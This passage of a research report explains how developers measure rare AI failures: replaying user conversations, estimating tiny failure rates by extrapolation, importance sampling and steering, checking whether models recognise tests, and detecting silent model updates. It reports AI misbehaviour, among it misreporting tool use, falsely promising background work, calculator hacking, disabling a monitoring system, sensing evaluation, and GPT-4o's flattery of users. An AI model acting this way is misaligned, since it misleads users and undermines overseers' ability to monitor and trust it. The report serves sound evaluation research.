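Outside assessors can't normally see users' private conversations with a company's models, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

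Predictions from WildChat missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a behaviour less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat's users also differ from current ChatGPT users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. Still, predictions from conversations two to three years out of date had average errors only about 40% larger than predictions from the previous model's deployment.

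Errors differed greatly between kinds of behaviour, which the averages don't show. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) picked out six behaviours that are most relevant when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, such as misreporting tools and promising to work in the background. Errors for these were on average about 37 times as large as for the rest. An average of ratios is sensitive to a few extreme cases, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Larger errors for these behaviours are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations used had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

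Old conversations can still reveal a new behaviour if it depends more on the model than on the request. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages at about the rate seen in real use, although people had written those messages at least a year before the model existed. By OpenAI's standard of 10 sightings for each of up to 10 unknown behaviours, an outsider with 100,000 replies could detect only behaviours that occur at least 20 times per 100,000 replies, a threshold seven times higher than for the GPT-5.4 sample.

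Outsiders also lack the model's full reasoning, which the grader uses to judge dishonesty. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the missing reasoning mattered most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts. The error for that behaviour roughly tripled.

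### Traffic that the sample leaves out

The 700,000 conversations are a sample drawn only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history, and conversations by OpenAI employees and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and all use of the models through other companies' software. For technical reasons, they excluded any conversation with an attached file.

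These gaps are unlikely to be random. Someone who wants help with something embarrassing or illegal has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat, and an attached contract or spreadsheet gives the model different opportunities to misreport its work. The resulting bias could differ in direction between behaviours, and a longer window would not reduce it. Williams and colleagues make clear that the measured rates describe ordinary text conversations by consumers who share their data.

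Coding agents show how different the excluded uses can be. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the unit of observation is a coding task by an OpenAI employee, which can involve many actions on real files and systems. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of these tasks and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Its monitor flagged 34 such actions for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 63 and 135 per 100,000 tasks. The list of 20 ChatGPT behaviours has no equivalent category, so even a perfect measurement of ChatGPT would not have produced these figures.

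### Whether the model recognises a test

Because models may behave better when they recognise a test, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations as tests, and 5.12% of about 224,000 simulated ones. For six groups of conventional tests, it classified between 98.9% and 100% as tests. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

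That experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked. The researchers also checked how often the model raised the possibility in its own reasoning that its alignment was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The rate in real conversations was 2.6 times the simulated rate, but both were far below the rates in conventional tests.

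The close match may not hold for newer models or for coding. When OpenAI replayed the coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of the gap may reflect differences between models, because the original traffic came from several. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That result is reassuring only to the extent that models mention in their reasoning when they recognise a test.

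OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a judge sees the real and simulated versions of a task and has to pick the real one. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI counted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in real conversations in March, which didn't require a realistic simulation. The grader still found the model's reasoning mentioning a test in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies.

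## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in 1 of every 10 million conversations. A developer who grades one million conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. If the public has 100 million conversations with the model each week, about ten of them will include such help. To estimate the rate to within 20% by counting, the developer needs about 96 cases, the same number as for road deaths, and would have to grade nearly a billion conversations to find them.

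Researchers have tried to estimate such rates from far fewer answers. They extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test, sample from a model that misbehaves more often, or concentrate on the prompts where failures cluster. Most of this work is recent, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "still in its infancy". In this section, an observation is one answer to one prompt.

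### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces such a response its elicitation probability. Two prompts that have so far produced only refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities, so measuring these gives more information than recording that both prompts were refused. Jones and colleagues measure them for a small set of prompts, estimate how fast the highest one grows as the set gets larger, and extend the trend to the number of prompts expected in use.

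The justification comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Just as the average of many independent values tends towards a bell curve, the highest of them tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises.

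They apply this to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with the elicitation probability $p$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, an exponential fall means that its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The worst of $n$ prompts has a score that roughly one prompt in $n$ reaches. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ therefore gives its expected level:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

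Because $a$ is negative, the score rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The tenth highest represents the worst of 100 prompts. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 therefore reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line through these two points implies that each further tenfold increase reduces it by a third of its current value.

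| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

*Invented figures. The first two rows come from the test and the rest are forecasts.*

The forecast is sensitive to the failure probabilities of the riskiest prompts. For 100,000 prompts, it would be 1 in 16 if the riskiest prompt's probability had been about three times as high, and 1 in 340 if it had been a third as high. Fitting the line to ten prompts reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

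Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a model to write 100,000 prompts for each. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation instead of generating thousands of answers. From at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

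The average error was much larger: 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

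The probability of one exact sentence is only a proxy for the probability of a harmful answer, because many other sentences give the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher, which left less room for error.

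The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test and think the method could go further. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold the water is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow readings would not reveal it. A kind of prompt too rare to appear among the first 1,000 could break the trend in the same way.

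### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes failures common by drawing answers from a different model, then corrects for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model of interest gives answer $x$ to a certain prompt, and $q(x)$ the probability that a less safe version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is the sum of $p(x)h(x)$ over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing:

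$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $h(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over answers from the less safe model. A tester can therefore draw $k$ answers from that model and calculate

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Each term's expected value is the true rate, so the estimate is unbiased for any number of draws. The only condition is that the less safe model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

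Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the less safe one fails half the time. In the ideal case, every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the less safe model, so each one counts as 0.0002 of a failure. With 500 answers from the less safe model, the standard error is about 4.5% of the original model's failure rate. Sampling the original model directly would take 5 million answers to reach the same precision.

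Suppose that half of the original model's failures are of a second kind, which the less safe model produces only once in 100,000 answers. Each of these has a weight of 5. Only about one in 200 samples of 500 answers will contain such a failure. The tester will usually miss them and report half the true rate, but when one turns up, the estimate will be 100 times too high. The estimates average out to the right answer, but their standard error is about seven times the rate itself.

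Long answers make this worse. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. A consistent difference of 5% per token becomes a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made their less safe versions by steering. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless examples, and added a multiple of that difference while the model wrote. To keep the two models close, they blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switched to the original alone after the first part of the answer. From that point on, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token is exactly 1, so the rest of the answer cannot inflate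 the weight. They chose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling gave rates similar to those from the 10,000 attempts, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

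That saving is far below the 10,000-fold saving of the ideal case. The check also covers only moderately rare failures, because Angell and colleagues left out any request for which direct sampling found no failures. Direct sampling needs about 10,000 attempts, on average, to find a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check this way.

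Steering also needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect when the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this by retraining a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far the copy moved from the original. They tested the method on events whose true rates they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training. The models were tiny, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, 95% of repeated runs gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true rate for these events.

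### Interpolating between two models

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe model, but they extrapolate a trend instead of using weights. At each token, they blend the raw scores that the two models give to every possible next token. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the blend, from the less safe model at $\alpha = 0$ to the original at $\alpha = 1$. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common enough to count. In their data, the logarithm of that rate was roughly linear in $\alpha$ once the rate fell below 50%, so they extend the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

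Suppose the blended model complies 40% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by four. Three more steps give 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,600, for the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B and a version with its tendency to refuse removed. They chose prompts on which the original model never complied in 100 attempts, and asked which of them would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000. Interpolation distinguished these prompts from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling did.

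Both comparisons have limitations. The test measured how well the method ranks prompts, so it would not detect a method that made every rate ten times too high. The version of importance sampling used the less safe model unmodified, apparently without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to limit the weights. Interpolation avoids enormous weights but loses the guarantee of being right on average. If the line bends between the last measured point and the original model, collecting more answers will not correct the estimate.

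### Finding the prompts where failures cluster

Those tests of importance sampling and interpolation used fixed prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead estimated a failure rate over many versions of a prompt. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks, which could be filled in to give about 100,000 versions of each problem. They weighted every version equally, asked the model for several answers to each, and counted a failure when the majority vote was wrong.

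The failures were unevenly spread. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. The model rarely failed on versions with other fractions.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such clusters automatically. The method starts by choosing every value of every blank equally often. After a batch of tests, it calculates how often each value appears among the failures, with weights that correct for values it has oversampled. It then moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares and draws another batch. The method is named after the quantity its updates reduce, cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two distributions.

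After ten rounds, the tester estimates the failure rate by importance sampling, weighting each failure by its version's original probability divided by its new one. Kim and colleagues drew between 10% and 50% of the samples uniformly from all versions. At 10%, no failure can have a weight above ten, which limits how much a failure outside the known clusters can distort the estimate.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with 16 votes per version. With four votes per version on the same problem, the saving was a factor of 1.06. Across the 17 combinations of model and problem with the most votes and 10% equal sampling, the median saving was a factor of about 4.6, and the second largest was a factor of 17.

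A simple calculation suggests why the savings are often small. Suppose one value appears in 5% of versions and causes 80% of the failures, though failures are rare even there. The best sampling plan uses that value in about 31% of tests and needs 2.5 times fewer tests than sampling all versions equally. The other 20% of failures are spread thinly across the remaining versions and take nearly as much work to find as before. If the value caused 99% of the failures, the saving would be about tenfold.

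Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each version and checked their intervals against a billion simulated draws from them. The check covers only failure rates well above the 1 in 100,000 implied by "five nines" (99.999% reliability). The savings grew with the number of votes, because voting removes random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones. Users normally get one answer without a vote, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well in that case.

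### Models that outsiders can only query

An outside assessor usually cannot steer, retrain or blend a company's model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It has so far covered two behaviours, extremely long answers and endless repetition.

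One study estimated the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would give an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. It started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. It then made small changes to those prompts, keeping only the changes whose answers stayed above 878 tokens, until there were 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new answers exceeded 1,719 tokens, and after another round the longest tenth exceeded 8,118. In the last set, about a third passed 20,000. The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000, and it took 3,700 answers. Direct sampling would have found about one such case in the same number of answers.

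This works because an answer's length measures how close it came to the threshold. The chance that an agent will delete a database is harder to estimate this way, because an agent that did not delete it may give no sign of how close it came.

RareTrap also needs a precise distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues create one by using a small model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. Few users write anything similar, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared them, but the researchers say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in use.

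### How good the samplers are

Importance sampling depends on a sampler that produces the same failures as the original model, in roughly the same proportions. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current methods do this. The researchers drew a billion answers from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts. They searched the answers for behaviours that a simple text rule can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. This produced 21 tasks with accurately known rates, between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and real examples of each behaviour.

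No method produced faithful samples from a small number of answers. Steering and specially written instructions improved little after about 100,000 answers. Steering met the minimum standard, which was to show the behaviour in at least 10% of answers, on only 12 of the 21 tasks. Training a copy of the model on genuine examples eventually gave better samplers, but it took about a million answers to catch up with steering and written instructions. The method of Angell and colleagues may have worked better on harmful requests because researchers already knew how to weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

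Xun and colleagues also estimated the known rates using 960 answers from each sampler. The best method without blending was wrong by a factor of about four on average, after using about 4 million answers in total. About 3 million of those were sampled directly to find training examples, and counting the behaviour in them would have given even the rarest rate to within about 18%. A finished sampler can produce more examples with little computation, but it was less accurate than counting for measuring these rates.

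The errors also had a direction. The number of answers that a sampler needs for an accurate estimate is roughly

$$\frac{e^{D}}{\text{share of its answers that show the behaviour}}$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more likely a genuine failure is among the original model's failures than among the sampler's. If $D$ is 10 and half of the answers show the behaviour, the sampler needs about 44,000 answers. Samplers that needed fewer than the 960 available showed little overall tendency to guess too high or too low, although single estimates were noisy. The others mostly underestimated the rate, because they had missed some kinds of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring such estimates that reflects the different costs of the two errors, since a low estimate can hide a real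 failure while a high one wastes effort on a false alarm.

One way to avoid a distorted sampler is to use only the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause the model partway through many answers and decide which ones to continue. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look likely to turn harmful. The researchers might continue each of those two 25 times, with each continuation counting as 0.0004 of the total, and use another 50 continuations for the remaining 98. If five continuations of the first two end in a failure and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased however badly they guess which answers will turn harmful, though bad guesses make it noisy. If the developer later changes the definition of a failure, the same answers can be graded again, whereas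 a sampler built for the old definition may hardly ever produce failures of the new kind.

### What each estimate describes

These savings are not comparable, because each method estimates a different quantity.

| Method | What the estimate describes | Check against direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The riskiest of many prompts from one source | Up to 90,000 prompts, mostly for one exact sentence |
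| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to one fixed prompt | Rates down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Interpolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Answers to one fixed prompt | 100,000 answers per prompt, for ranking only |
| Cross-entropy method (Kim and colleagues) | Equally weighted versions of one mathematics problem | A billion draws from stored answers |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Artificial strings of tokens | Four comparisons |

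A developer can combine some of these methods. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the risk of 7,725 reworded requests, then used the estimates for 30% of them to forecast the highest risk among the rest. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but the team had split the requests at random, so both groups came from the same source. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test prompts and "deployment" prompts from one pool.

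A model's overall failure rate can change because users change what they ask. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 times on a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations, for an overall rate of 1 in 10 million. If a trick spreads on a forum and that kind of prompt becomes ten times as common, the overall rate rises to 1 in a million. At 100 million conversations a week, that is an increase from ten failures a week to a hundred. The estimate of 1 in 1,000 is still correct, but only observing the traffic can show how common that kind of prompt has become.

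Small changes in wording can affect the estimated risk as much. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for a single prompt therefore does not reliably predict the risk when the next person asks for the same thing in different words.

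New tools change what the model can do as well as what users ask of it. None of these tests involved a model carrying out a long task with tools, although Yang and colleagues give deleting a production database as an example of the failures they hope to measure. A failure rate estimated from chat answers cannot include actions the model had no way to take when the tester collected those answers.

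Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on live traffic and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. The highest probability so far would serve as an early warning because it would rise before the model failed. But the developer would still learn about a new kind of risky prompt only after someone had used it.

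## Models that change while they are being observed

Developers often change a deployed model, the instructions it receives or the software that runs it while keeping the product's name, so an observer may not know that an observation period covers two different systems.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported an early and much-disputed measurement of this kind of change. It compared the answers of two versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three months apart, to the same questions. In the paper's first edition, 500 of the questions asked whether a number was prime. The March version answered 97.6% of these correctly and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

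Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers GPT-4 was tested on were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime", or none by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They interpreted this as a change in how GPT-4 guessed, not a loss of ability.

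Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own.

| Version | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

*Calculated from the breakdown of answers in Chen and colleagues.*

These results support only part of the objection. The June version did call almost everything composite, but the March version got 70% of the composites right, which a habit of answering "prime" can't explain. The difference probably arises because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range tested. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easier composites.

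The June version had also stopped showing any working. Although the prompt asked it to think step by step, its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4. That instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made no difference in June. This change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model lost ability, but a statement about its typical behaviour must still account for it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can break people's products just as a loss of ability would.

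OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates, so it was clear that the June version had to be observed afresh. Later changes to the model were harder to see.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on the 25th, and by Sunday the 27th the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. Within a week, ChatGPT had served users the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

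OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

A larger trial would probably have produced the same misleading result with a smaller margin of error, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update, and believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. A longer trial might have helped more. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over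 time.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one every ten weeks. It didn't actively announce the 24 April update because it expected the change to be subtle, so an outsider measuring "GPT-4o" that spring had no reason to start a new observation window on that date.

### Weeks of degraded answers from Claude

A model's behaviour can also change even when its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced several weeks of poor answers to faults in the software used to run Claude models.

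On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers during the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software drop the most likely next word. Anthropic released fixes between 2 and 12 September, although the routing fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

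About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the faults were hard to detect. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the company's tests didn't show the decline. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback.

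The fault was also hard to detect from overall rates. Suppose a behaviour normally appears in 100 of every 100,000 requests, and twice as often in misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 100.8 per 100,000. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, detecting that rise would take about 246 million graded requests from before the fault and as many from after it. Even if 16% were misrouted, it would take about 660,000 from each period. But a developer who records which server answered each request can compare misrouted requests directly with the rest, which would take about 23,500 from each group.

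### Six changes to Claude Code in seven weeks

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a similar case, in which three changes made Claude Code worse. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Anthropic reversed all three, making six changes in total.

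| Dates | What differed from normal | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Less reasoning by default | 22 |
| 26 March–6 April | Less reasoning, and the deletion bug | 12 |
| 7–9 April | The deletion bug | 3 |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | 6 |
| 16–19 April | The new line in the system prompt | 4 |

*Calculated from Anthropic's dates. The setup returned to normal on 20 April.*

Only the first of these periods was long enough to measure one setup for two weeks. A two-week measurement starting on 1 April would have covered three setups.

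Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem, but one test in a broader set it ran later showed a 3% drop. The programming interface (API) through which other companies use the models was unaffected, so an assessor testing Claude through it would have found nothing wrong.

People who kept records of their own use had better evidence, because those records covered the product they were actually using. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses, and found that the model had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. Such files are not a random sample of Claude Code's traffic, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

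### Whether an update restarts the window

When a model is updated, the observation period starts again for any claim about the new version. Earlier observations still count towards claims about the product over a stated period, such as how often ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025. Climatologists apply a similar rule when they ask for homogeneous records, although they are concerned with changes to the thermometer rather than the weather.

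It makes little difference whether the developer changed the weights, the system prompt or the serving software. Adding one line to a prompt lowered Claude Code's scores, and a routing fault degraded Claude's answers without changing the model. When a fault affects only some requests, the developer can keep the same observation window for the unaffected requests and analyse the affected ones separately.

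Restarting observation after every small change may leave no period long enough to be useful. A developer can instead keep a dated log of changes, calculate the rate for each setup, and combine periods whose rates agree. The test for a difference can use the lower threshold for dates known in advance, but with only a few thousand graded conversations from each side of an update, it could easily miss a rise in the rate from 100 to 200 per 100,000.

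Releasing an update gradually gives much better evidence. If a random half of users receive the new version first, the developer can compare both versions over the same days, so ordinary variation between weeks affects both equally. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had this advantage, but the company had not set up a way to measure flattery.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three rules for responding to model changes. A large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require the developer to update its documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, safety filters or routing would go into a public log. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that companies might keep behaviour steady on the chosen prompts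 while it drifts elsewhere.

### What outsiders can tell

Outsiders can't rely on the documentation to learn that a model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through an API. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in those results. None of the seven with a chatbot disclosed which dated version was behind it. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Six of the nine had terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. One researcher assigned the scores and a co-author checked the evidence, using only what the companies made public.

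An outsider can also send the same request repeatedly and watch for a change in the answer. Some companies return the model's probabilities for the next token along with its answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each one company's service for one model. They compared the average probabilities in each 24 hours with those in the next 24, and reported a change only when the difference was far outside its usual range. At the prices they assumed, this costs 14 cents per endpoint per year.

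In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 a year per endpoint tracked. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a two-week window has about a 3% chance of containing one, and a six-month window about 35%. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose endpoints were tracked for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

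Many companies don't return probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes from the answers alone. They look for prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that a model set to choose the likelier one sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the answers disappears. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

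These trackers can show that something changed, but it may be only the hardware, and they can't show whether misbehaviour became more common. An alarm is therefore a reason to measure the rate of misbehaviour again. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a similar check for businesses that build on hosted models, with automatic tests that block an update until it meets their standards. Trackers can also miss faults that affect only some requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a tracker that sends one request an hour has an 82% chance of having none of its requests misrouted in a day. And a tracker that uses the API can't detect a new system prompt in the company's own chatbot.

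Daily tests of ability are easier to interpret but noisier. In a nine-day trial of *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark that runs every day, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores dipped slightly on 26 and 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests that the change may have caused the dips, but the trial was too short to show how often such dips occur by chance.

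A model's performance can also vary without any announced change. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months, with the version and settings fixed. Regular cycles consistent with daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its performance. The study covered only one problem and one model, but it suggests comparing results from the same time of day and day of the week.

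### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

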